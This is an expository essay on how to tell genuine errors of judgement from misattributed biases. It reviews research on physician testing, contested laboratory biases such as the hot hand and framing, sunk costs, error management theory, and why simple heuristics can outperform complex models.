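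Economists have found a way to look for errors of judgement without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk from information available at the time of the visit, then looked for patients whom doctors had tested despite a low predicted risk or left untested despite a high one.

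A mismatch with the algorithm doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong, because the doctor could see things that weren't in the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the patients. Patients with a low predicted risk rarely benefited from testing. Many with a high predicted risk went untested and later had serious heart problems or died. Some hospital shifts also test more patients than others, for reasons that have little to do with who comes in. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during those shifts, so it's unlikely that doctors had good reasons, missing from the data, for not testing them.

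This study uses outcomes, but it avoids selecting on failure because it starts from all the patients and predicts their risk without using information about how any of them fared. It found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A collection of missed heart attacks would have revealed only the second problem. Fear of lawsuits or payment for each test might explain too much testing, but neither easily explains both errors.

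Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that doctors made systematic errors in judging risk. Their evidence about why is more tentative. Doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. This looks like representativeness bias, and the evidence for it comes from a comparison with patients whom the same doctors judged correctly, which reviewers don't have when they find a bias in a single missed diagnosis.

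## Biases found in the laboratory and later disputed

Psychologists who study biases write their own questions, so they can choose ones that people will probably get wrong. In the early 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the letter R appears more often as the first letter of a word or as the third. Most people chose the first, although R is more common in the third position. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to the availability heuristic, because words that start with R come to mind more easily.

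The psychologist Lola Lopes (1991), in *The Rhetoric of Irrationality*, examined how studies like this one had persuaded people that human judgement is poor. Collins (2018), in a blog post of the same title, quotes her asking why the study used R and not B. Lopes counted 12 consonants that are more common in the first position and 8 that are more common in the third. Tversky and Kahneman chose all their letters from the group of 8. Someone who always answered "first" would be right about 12 of the 20 consonants, but wrong about every letter in the experiment.

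Lopes did not think Tversky and Kahneman had chosen the letters maliciously. Someone who says that B is more common in the first position of a word than in the third may know the answer or may have relied on what came to mind. R is more common in the third position, so only relying on what comes to mind leads to the answer "first". Asking about R therefore helps to show how people judge, but it can't show how well they judge in general. Lopes argued that readers had drawn conclusions about how well people judge anyway. By her account, about a fifth of the citations to Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article in *Science* came from outside psychology, and all of those used it to support the unqualified claim that people are poor decision-makers.

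The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, reports that when he and two colleagues repeated the experiment using all the consonants, people's answers followed the true frequencies closely but were less extreme. The researchers also measured availability directly, by how many words people could produce and how quickly they produced the first one. Neither measure predicted the answers.

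The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear in studies, which often ask them which of two cities is larger and how sure they are. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, imagine someone who knows only that Canberra is Australia's capital and guesses that the capital is the larger city. Among the country's 20 largest cities, this guess is right for 14 of the 19 pairs that include Canberra, so being about 75 percent confident is reasonable. But if an experimenter compares Canberra only with Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide, the person will be wrong every time.

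In 1991, Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. On a selected set of questions, participants answered 52.9 percent correctly and were 66.7 percent confident on average. On randomly drawn pairs of large German cities, they answered 71.7 percent correctly and were 70.8 percent confident. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern. The difference remained after the reviewers allowed for the possibility, suggested by some researchers, that the random questions were just easier.

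Hindsight bias also becomes less common when the questions are representative, but it doesn't disappear. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a 1997 experiment by Winman in which 42 percent of the selected questions produced hindsight bias, compared with 29 percent of the representative ones.

### Which findings become famous

Researchers can also favour findings of error when they decide what to cite. In 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Lee Roy Beach counted citations to studies of judgement published over about a decade. Only slightly more of the studies reported poor judgement than good, but researchers had cited those reporting poor judgement about six times as often.

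Citation counts can't show whether studies of poor judgement are cited more because readers prefer bad news about human reasoning or because those studies were more original. Evans's *In defense of the citation bias in the judgment literature* (1984) objected that the count had left out research on deductive reasoning, where it would be hard to find many articles that reported good performance. If people do reason badly in some area, an accurate literature on it will mostly report poor performance.

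Krueger and Funder (2004), in *Towards a balanced social psychology*, argued more broadly that psychologists treat good behaviour as an uninteresting default and find violations of a norm more informative. As a result, in their view, researchers wrongly label some behaviour as error, and they collect errors that contradict one another without explaining how people ever judge well. Krueger and Funder wanted psychologists to study the whole range of performance and develop theories that explain successes as well as mistakes.

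One of their examples is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone else. In the two best-known versions, 63 and 48 percent of participants obeyed to the end. But Milgram ran 18 versions, and the usual summary leaves out how widely obedience varied across them, from 0 to 93 percent, with an average of 37.5 percent. That average depends on which versions Milgram chose to run, so it isn't a natural rate of obedience either.

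Kruger and Savitsky (2004) replied that this charge was partly true but overstated, and that the supposed harm to the field was mostly imaginary. More recent evidence suggests that the imbalance can be large in at least one field. In *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025) classified 112 papers about biases and data visualization. They judged 71 to be largely negative about human judgement and none to be purely positive. A paper could count as positive only if it mentioned no flaws at all, so the lack of positive papers is weaker evidence of imbalance than the 71 negative ones.

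Journals may also prefer statistically significant results, which is a different kind of selection. Renkewitz, Fuchs and Fiedler (2011), in *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research?*, reanalysed two collections of studies on judgement and decision-making and found signs of this preference in both. This preference can make a real effect look larger than it is, whether the effect reflects well or badly on people.

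### Gigerenzer's "bias bias"

Gigerenzer goes further and argues that researchers often show a "bias bias", which he defines as a tendency to see systematic biases when there is "only unsystematic error or no verifiable error at all". He attributes it to three mistakes: ignoring how small samples behave, treating random error as systematic, and assuming that logically equivalent statements give a listener the same information.

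Gigerenzer's example of random error comes from a 1978 study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. On average, they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Psychologists attributed this to availability, reasoning that people hear a lot about rare causes such as tornadoes and botulism. Gigerenzer attributes it to regression toward the mean, which occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly related. For example, tall fathers have sons who are shorter than they are, on average, but this doesn't mean that heights are becoming more alike, because tall sons also have shorter fathers on average.

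If the students' errors were random, the apparent bias should reverse when researchers start from the estimates instead of the true numbers. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study in 2005 and found this reversal. For causes that people thought killed between 10 and 100 Americans a year, the true numbers were roughly 50 to 500, so people now seemed to underestimate rare causes.

The mistake about logical content concerns framing, where different descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. Patients are more willing to have an operation if the doctor says 90 percent of patients are alive five years later than if the doctor says 10 percent are dead. Gigerenzer argues that patients reasonably treat the wording as a hint. In experiments, between 80 and 94 percent of participants chose to describe the operation by its survival rate when told that fewer patients survived without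 surgery. A patient who hears "90 percent survive" can often infer that the speaker thinks the operation helps.

Gigerenzer gives a similar explanation of the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first and a one-third chance that nobody dies under the second, most people prefer the second. The wording of the certain option is incomplete, since "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. When researchers in several later studies completed the wording ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the difference in preferences between the two versions disappeared.

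### The hot hand

The clearest case of a mistaken bias claim concerns basketball. Players and coaches believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief in 1985. Their strongest evidence came from 26 Cornell University players who each took 100 undefended shots from a fixed distance. For all but one player, they found no sign that three hits in a row made another hit more likely. They concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

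About thirty years later, the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the comparison. It already appears with three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, the table shows how many flips come straight after a head, and what share of those flips are heads:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 100% |
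| HHT | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them contain a flip that follows a head. The average share in those six is:

(1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42 percent

Most people expect the answer to be 50 percent. The coin is still fair, and four of the eight flips that follow a head in the table are heads. The average is lower because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH contains two heads that follow a head, but it counts the same as THT, where the only flip that follows a head is a tail.

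Researchers run into this problem when they calculate a separate share for each basketball player. It remains even with 100 shots per player, because a player who makes half of them will take only about 12 that follow three hits in a row. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, the expected share of hits among those shots is about 46 percent for a player with no hot hand. Such a player should appear to shoot slightly worse after a run of hits, so a player who appears to shoot equally well is actually shooting better.

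This reversed the conclusion drawn from the original data. Gigerenzer reports that when Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the shots, a substantial number of the players showed a pattern consistent with the hot hand. On average it raised their success rate by 11 percentage points, roughly the difference between an average three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the very best. The players had been right to keep believing in the hot hand, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had described as an illusion so powerful that most people would not even consider that they might be wrong.

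The correction doesn't show that a hot player should take more shots in a real game, where defenders respond, or that fans judge the size of the effect correctly. It also doesn't justify a gambler's expectation of tails after three heads in a row. Gigerenzer accepts that this is a genuine fallacy, because the next flip is heads half the time.

Gigerenzer's defence of another intuition about chance is less convincing. People tend to think that HHHHHT is more likely than HHHHHH, although the two are equally likely in six flips. Gigerenzer points out that a string with a change in it is more likely to turn up somewhere in a longer sequence than an unbroken run of the same length. Of the 16 possible sequences of four flips, 4 contain HHT but only 3 contain HHH. In 20 flips, the chance of seeing HHHT is about 75 percent, compared with about 50 percent for HHHH. People usually see long sequences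 in life, so the intuition may come from accurate experience. But someone who relies on that experience when asked about exactly six flips is answering a question about longer sequences instead.

### Correct reasoning from an unreliable memory

Gigerenzer treats random error as an alternative to bias. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, show how it can produce one. In their model, a person's memory contains a number of past episodes, each marked 1 if a certain event happened and 0 if it didn't. To estimate the event's probability, the person counts the 1s and divides by the number of episodes, which is the correct method. But the person has a small chance, d, of misreading any mark. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

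P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

Suppose d is 0.1 and an event happened in 5 of 100 episodes. On average, the person will miss 0.5 of the 5 real cases and wrongly count 9.5 of the other 95, which gives an estimate of 14 percent. For an event that happened in 95 episodes, the average estimate is 86 percent. A rare event offers many more chances to count a false case than to miss a real one, and the two errors balance only at 50 percent. Psychologists have long known that people avoid extreme probabilities in this way, and call the pattern conservatism.

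The model also explains why people's estimates for the parts of something tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. If a symptom has n possible causes that can't occur together, the sum of the separate estimates will exceed the estimate for "any of these causes" by an average of (n − 1)d. With four causes and d at 0.1, the excess is 30 percentage points. But estimates for an event and its opposite, such as rain and no rain, should add up to 100 percent on average, and experimenters have found both patterns.

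Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from a combination of estimates in which the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Here is an example with d at 0.1:

| | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Every estimate is wrong, but the first two add up to 0.92 and so do the last two. In data from two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's estimates came very close to satisfying this rule on average. It's hard to see why that would happen if people were using heuristics that ignore probability theory, since the biases in four estimates would have to cancel by chance.

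The model explains the conjunction fallacy less well. This is the error of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and had been concerned about discrimination as a student. In some versions of the task, more than 80 percent of people rated her as more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. In the model, random errors sometimes put the estimate for both above the estimate for one, but at most half the time.

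Costello and Watts blame the higher rate on confusing features of the original task. When experimenters asked people to bet, or offered "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, between 10 and 50 percent committed the fallacy. Those rates are consistent with the model, but the range is too wide to test it very strictly. Costello and Watts also note that the model's 50 percent limit assumes, unrealistically, that people misremember single and combined events equally often.

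Even if the model is right, people's estimates are biased in the usual sense, because they err in a predictable direction. Someone whose estimates of a 5 percent risk average 14 percent will probably spend too much on preventing it. The students who overestimated deaths from rare causes were biased in the same sense, which is a weakness in Gigerenzer's reply. Random error changes the explanation for the bias and perhaps the remedy, since a person who reasons correctly from an unreliable memory needs better records more than a lesson in probability.

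### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, when stopping would be better. Unlike the error in the Linda problem, this is a mistake that people often allege after a real project has failed.

Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a project that needs another $3 million and will then be worth $5 million. The company should finish the project, because it will end up $2 million better off than if it stops. A reviewer who later sees that the company spent $11 million on something worth $5 million could easily call this the sunk cost fallacy. If the project needed another $6 million instead, the company should stop. The $8 million already spent is irrelevant in both cases.

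In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends some decisions that people would normally condemn as honouring sunk costs. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which a person wants the sacrifices that others have made for a goal not to be in vain. Nobody can undo those sacrifices, but whether they contributed to a success still depends on what people do next. Someone who cares about that has a reason to continue that is partly about the future.

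*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* makes a related argument about a person's own projects. It accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment is not sunk while the person can still change its significance. A tendency to honour sunk costs can also be useful. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who buys a concert ticket on Friday because they know that having paid will make them go on Saturday.

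These arguments don't excuse every case. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) is sympathetic to Kelly but says his paper doesn't help defend the managers of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Wanting to give past sacrifices a purpose is also a weak reason to continue when success is very unlikely, because a second failure won't give them one. Any new sacrifices required also count against continuing.

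Gwern Branwen's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* gives more practical reasons to persist. Changing projects has its own disadvantages, and people who always move to the most promising new idea may never finish anything or learn how their ideas would have turned out. Past spending can also be evidence about the future. If a repair is equally likely to take any whole number of weeks from one to ten, the chance of finishing in the next week rises from 10 percent at the start to 100 percent if the repair is still unfinished after nine weeks.

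This evidence can also count against continuing. Suppose there was initially a 50 percent chance that the repair was possible. After nine unsuccessful weeks, that chance has fallen to about 9 percent. Whether the worker should try for a tenth week depends on what the week costs and what the repair is worth.

Branwen concedes that passing up a better option because of past spending is a fallacy in a simple model. If one option will return $10 and another $6, having chosen the second before is no reason to choose it again. He also thinks sunk costs probably do cause trouble in large organisations. The British and French governments continued with the supersonic airliner Concorde despite its poor commercial prospects, and politicians and officials had their own interests in continuing. That may have harmed the public without anyone reasoning badly.

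Branwen describes a mouse experiment that separated past investment from future prospects. Researchers put an intruder near nursing mothers. Some mothers had raised four pups from the start, some had raised eight until the researchers removed four a few hours earlier, and some still had eight. The first two groups defended their pups about equally, and less fiercely than the third, so the mothers were responding to the number of pups they had left rather than the number they had fed. A reviewer of one failed project has no such comparison, and may be unable to tell whether the managers continued because of what they had spent or because they expected to succeed.

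### The case for the laboratory findings

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), arguing that he had misrepresented their position and ignored important evidence. They had never claimed that heuristics were generally bad. With Paul Slovic, they had described them in 1982 as "highly economical and usually effective", although they also lead to systematic errors. Gigerenzer had argued that many biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky replied that judgements of frequency also show large, systematic biases.

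Results from the Linda problem support them on this point. Experimenters can ask how many women in a group like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. Costello and Watts, who are not defending the heuristics explanation, report that this wording lowers the rate of the conjunction fallacy from over 80 percent to between 20 and 40 percent. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found in 1983 that similar wording reduced the fallacy but did not eliminate it.

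Gigerenzer's own research on medical tests can be read in a similar way. When he and his colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the relevant figures for a mammogram as probabilities, only 21 percent could work out the chance that a woman with a positive result had breast cancer. After training in how to turn such figures into counts of patients, 87 percent could. This is good evidence against the idea that biases cannot be corrected. But most of the doctors got the answer wrong before the training, and published test results often come as probabilities.

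Some of the disputed findings also replicate well. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated 13 psychological experiments with more than 6,000 participants and again found anchoring, the framing effect in the disease problem and a smaller sunk-cost effect. These results show that people respond as the original experimenters reported, but not whether the responses are errors, because the same responses would also recur if people were making reasonable inferences from incomplete wording.

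Gigerenzer (2024) recalls in *The rationality wars* that a famous experiment, in which words about old age seemed to make people walk more slowly, failed to replicate. Kahneman had praised this line of research in a bestselling book and later admitted he had done so uncritically. Hindsight bias has held up, but it may be smaller than its reputation suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which means knowing the outcome explained about 3 percent of the variation in people's judgements. They estimated that at most 7 to 27 percent of people might decide differently because of the bias, depending on the task and the information.

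The best argument for the laboratory findings is that experimenters can choose the standard for a correct answer before anyone responds. In the Linda problem, for example, every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, regardless of her actual job.

Critics can make a mistake that resembles hindsight. *Prejudices about Bias* (Fischhoff, 1985) lists proposing a different standard among the usual criticisms of research on biases. Someone who already knows which answer most people gave can often think of a question for which that answer would be correct. The criticism is more convincing when it leads to a new prediction that could fail. The idea that people were filling in missing information implied that completing the disease problem would remove the framing effect, and this prediction held.

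### Hindsight or the standard?

The two sides agree on the standard more often than their rhetoric suggests. *Ending the Rationality Wars* argues that the conflict looks much smaller once the main claims are separated from the rhetorical flourishes. Miller and Sanjurjo accepted probability theory and showed that earlier researchers had miscalculated what it predicts. Lopes did not deny that the letter R is more common in the third position, but she objected to generalising from letters that the experimenters had chosen because they were misleading.

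The disputes about framing, coin sequences and Kelly's defence of persistence concern the standard for judging bias. The disagreements are over whether a person should respond only to the literal content of a question, and whether it is reasonable to care about what becomes of past efforts. Learning how things turned out would not resolve any of them.

Choosing a standard is harder outside the laboratory. Gigerenzer points out that Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its modern foundations, thought it applied only to "small worlds", where people know all the possible states and consequences in advance. Roulette is a small world, but an emergency department usually isn't. Gigerenzer therefore prefers to judge a way of deciding by how well it works in its environment, which partly means asking how accurate simple rules are. This standard depends on outcomes, but they must come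 from a whole range of cases, including successes.

People rely on hindsight when they use a laboratory bias to explain a particular failure. Gigerenzer complains that psychologists have never defined heuristics such as availability precisely, so people can almost always find one that fits an error afterwards. Sunk-cost explanations are especially prone to hindsight, because people may call the same persistence determination if the project succeeds. In 2010, Deutsche Bank's research department published an article that listed 17 cognitive biases as explanations for the 2008 financial crisis. In 2017, the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its own conduct, which the US Department of Justice said had included misleading investors and contributed directly to the crisis.

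## Why the best available policy still produces failures

A doctor who follows the best available rule will still miss some diagnoses, and a reviewer who reads only those cases can easily find a bias in them. But the misses may be worth accepting, because preventing them might do more harm than good, a more elaborate rule might make more mistakes, or the extra thinking might take time that other patients need.

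### When one error is worse than the other

Suppose a disease is dangerous if a doctor leaves it untreated, but the treatment has side effects. Treating a patient who doesn't have the disease is a false positive, and failing to treat one who does is a false negative. Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of these errors, compared with making the right choice. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the expected costs are:

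- Treating: (1 − p) × C_FP
- Waiting: p × C_FN

The doctor should treat when waiting has the higher expected cost:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and then dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the probability above which a decision-maker acts. If a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent.

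For a patient with a 4 percent chance of having the disease, waiting has an expected cost of 0.04 × 19 = 0.76, and treating has an expected cost of 0.96 × 1 = 0.96. The doctor should therefore wait. But if 100 such patients come in, about 4 will have the disease, and the doctor will miss all of them. Patients just above the threshold produce the opposite error:

| Chance of disease | Cost of waiting, per 100 patients | Cost of treating, per 100 patients | Better choice | Resulting errors |
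|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 76 | 96 | Wait | 4 missed cases |
| 6% | 114 | 94 | Treat | 94 needless treatments |

The doctor judged every risk correctly and applied one rule throughout. Even so, a reviewer of missed diagnoses would see the 4 patients in the first row and might accuse the doctor of overconfidence, while a reviewer of side-effect complaints would see the 94 in the second row and might accuse the same doctor of exaggerating the danger.

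Even a modest difference in harm between the two errors can change the threshold a lot. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + z), where z is the harm from the worse error divided by the harm from the other. The threshold is 50 percent when the errors are equally bad, 20 percent when a miss is 4 times as bad, and 10 percent when it is 9 times as bad. Raising z from 19 to 99 lowers the threshold only from 5 percent to 1 percent.

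### Error management theory

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply this reasoning to evolution. According to error management theory, if one kind of error regularly harmed human ancestors more than another, natural selection should have favoured people who tended to make the less harmful one. Johnson (2013) gives the example of people who sometimes mistake sticks for snakes, which is harmless, but rarely mistake snakes for sticks, which can be deadly.

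Haselton and Nettle's model asks how strong the evidence for a snake must be before someone moves away. They measure its strength with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if there is a snake divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. With the two costs defined as before, a person should move away when:

likelihood ratio > (P(no snake) / P(snake)) × (C_FP / C_FN)

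This is the threshold rule again, with the rarity of snakes separated from the new evidence. Haselton and Nettle assume nine sticks for every snake. If ignoring a snake is 10 times as bad as fleeing from a stick, the required ratio is 9 × 1/10 = 0.9, so a person should flee even when the object looks slightly more like a stick than a snake. If ignoring a snake is 50 times as bad, the required ratio falls to 0.18. At that threshold, the chance of a snake is only about 2 percent, so someone who always flees at that level of risk will run from about 50 sticks for every snake.

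The theory fits some well-established errors. For example, people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is fading. Being ready too early for an approaching object usually does little harm, while being ready too late can be disastrous.

Known errors are easy to explain, so predictions made in advance are better evidence. Haselton and David Buss reasoned that desertion would have harmed ancestral women more than missing a chance at a committed partner. They predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, and found that women did. Other researchers predicted that fear of infection would make people associate harmless physical differences with disease. Students who had read about a local hepatitis outbreak associated disability with disease more strongly than other students did.

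Someone with a biased threshold for acting can still be good at discrimination, which is the ability to tell cases that need action from cases that don't. In Haselton and Buss's studies, men and women agreed closely about which behaviour on a date signalled more interest, with correlations above 0.90, but the men still overestimated women's sexual interest.

Even if the theory is right about where a bias came from, the bias may serve people badly now. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and the consequences of mistakes may have changed since the bias evolved. Haselton and Nettle themselves point out that people tend to fear snakes and spiders more than electrical outlets, which are much more dangerous today.

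McKay and Efferson's more basic criticism is that when one error does more harm than another, this justifies biased actions but does not by itself justify biased beliefs. A doctor who correctly believes that a patient has a 6 percent chance of disease already has enough reason to treat, and doesn't need to believe that the chance is 60 percent. Someone who hears an object approaching would also do best to estimate its arrival time correctly and then move early.

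A person who also exaggerates the probability can end up counting the same danger twice. Suppose a patient's true risk is 2 percent, but the doctor habitually triples such risks and estimates 6 percent. That estimate exceeds the 5 percent threshold, so the doctor treats the patient, with an expected loss of 0.98 compared with 0.38 for waiting. The threshold already accounts for the seriousness of a missed case, so exaggerating the risk only makes the decision worse.

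McKay and Efferson conclude that a biased belief can be useful only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. For instance, accurate estimates might take too much of the brain's energy. They criticize Haselton and Nettle for leaving out this assumption. Johnson later included it, describing such biases as the best way to manage errors "under cognitive and evolutionary constraints".

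### Simple rules and small samples

A biased rule can also be the more accurate one, even when all errors of the same size are equally bad. Suppose a hospital uses past patients to develop a rule for predicting how many days a new patient will stay. Statisticians divide the rule's average squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the difference between the true average stay for such a patient and the rule's average prediction across all the samples the hospital might have used. Variance is how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. Irreducible noise is the variation among patients that no rule could predict.

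Suppose one rule is simple and tends to predict stays that are two days too long. Another is more flexible and is right on average, but its predictions depend heavily on which past patients happened to be in the sample:

| | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error, before noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 2 | 1 | 2² + 1 = 5 |
| Flexible rule | 0 | 9 | 0² + 9 = 9 |

Noise adds the same amount to both rules' error, so the simple rule is better. But it would look more biased. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the simple rule's prediction is above the true average about 98 percent of the time, while the flexible rule's is above it only half the time. A reviewer could quickly spot and name the simple rule's error. The flexible rule's errors are larger, but they show no such pattern because they go in both directions.

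Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate variance with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and checked how well each curve predicted other days. The more bends a curve could have, the better it fitted the 30 days. But a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best, because the more flexible ones overfitted, meaning they also followed accidental ups and downs in the sample.

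Gigerenzer and Brighton then report tests of two simple rules. Tallying counts the clues in favour of each option and gives every clue the same weight. Take-the-best bases each choice on only one clue. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person first checks the most reliable clue, which might be whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. If only one city has a team, the person chooses that city and stops. Otherwise, the person checks the next clue.

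A clue's reliability, or validity, is the share of correct answers among the pairs where it gives an answer. If a clue gives an answer for 50 pairs of cities and picks the larger city in 40, its validity is 0.8. Take-the-best ignores any overlap between clues and uses only the first clue that gives an answer.

Researchers compared these rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best-fitting weight for every clue, on 20 data sets, including one about which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression was the most accurate on the data used to calculate its weights. On new data, tallying beat regression on average, and take-the-best beat both. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the others. When Gigerenzer's group asked expert audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best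 to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

The comparison with more powerful methods was disputed at first. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on the city problem against a neural network and three other complex methods. Take-the-best won or tied when the methods learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. Brighton then noticed that the test included cities the methods had already learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When he tested several complex methods only on new cities, take-the-best was more accurate at every sample size.

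Managers use similar rules. *Taking Heuristics Seriously* (Gigerenzer, 2016) describes an airline whose managers treat customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for nine months. Two business professors, annoyed that managers wouldn't adopt more complex models, tested this rule against a model that also used how often customers had bought. The simple rule classified 77 percent of the airline's customers correctly, and the complex model 74 percent. For a clothing retailer, the figures were 83 and 75 percent, and for an online CD shop the two methods tied.

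The managers' rule would be wrong about 230 out of 1,000 airline customers. A reviewer who read those 230 files would find loyal customers who travelled once a year, and would probably conclude that the managers should have looked at the whole purchase history. But the complex model, which did use that history, would have been wrong about 260. Gigerenzer jokes that someone could add the "hiatus fallacy" to the list of cognitive biases, as an example of what he calls the bias bias.

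### When simple rules lose

Simple rules lose their advantage as samples grow. Suppose the figures for the two hospital rules come from samples of 20 patients, and variance halves whenever the sample doubles. With 40 patients, both rules have an expected squared error of 4.5. With 100 patients, the simple rule's error is 4.2 and the flexible rule's is 1.8, because more data reduces variance but not bias. A hospital that has records of thousands of patients but still uses a rule it developed from 20 is probably making avoidable errors.

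How well a simple rule does also depends on the kind of problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton built artificial problems in which they knew the true relationship between the clues and the answer. They compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that reorders the clues by how useful each one remains after the earlier ones have failed to decide. Take-the-best did better when every clue was highly reliable but some separated more pairs than others, and worse when the clues were unrelated to one another. It had no bias in either case, and variance explained both results, so being unbiased didn't guarantee that it would do better.

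Earlier research suggested that tallying does well when the answer is hard to predict, the clues overlap, and there are no more than about ten past cases for each clue. Gigerenzer adds that heuristics do worse than calculation in a small world such as roulette, but that most real decisions only partly resemble a small world.

Success can also depend on how researchers measure it. Across seven investment problems, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 complex methods with dividing the money equally among all the options. The complex methods learned from ten years of stock data, but none was consistently better. Equal division ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted returns and fifth on another.

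These results are stronger evidence against too much flexibility than against using a lot of information. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention ridge regression, which uses all the clues but reduces their weights. This adds some bias but removes more variance, so it often predicts better than unbiased methods. A hospital that replaces a doctor's shortcut with a statistical model can therefore get some of the benefit of simplicity without ignoring most of what it knows about the patient.

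### The cost of thinking

Even if more thought would make a judgement more accurate, it might not be worth the time. An extra ten minutes with a patient who is almost certainly well may prevent a rare mistake, but other patients will wait longer. A reviewer who studies the mistake won't see the patients who would have waited longer.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, include this cost in their standard for a good way of thinking. The best heuristic, among those a person's brain can carry out, is the one with the highest value of:

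expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

People don't have to make this calculation before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and experience have already given them heuristics that approximate its result.

They apply the idea to anchoring. In numerical estimates, anchoring means starting from an initial number and not moving far enough away from it. Suppose someone's first guess about when a bus will arrive is 40 minutes too early. Each round of thought halves the remaining error but costs 3 points, and each minute of error in the final answer costs 1 point:

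| Rounds of thought | Remaining error (minutes) | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 15 | 16.25 |

The best choice is to stop after three rounds, which leaves the answer 5 minutes too close to the first guess. A fourth round would reduce error by 2.5 points but add a 3-point penalty for the round itself. Someone who always stopped at the right time would therefore show a systematic bias towards the first guess.

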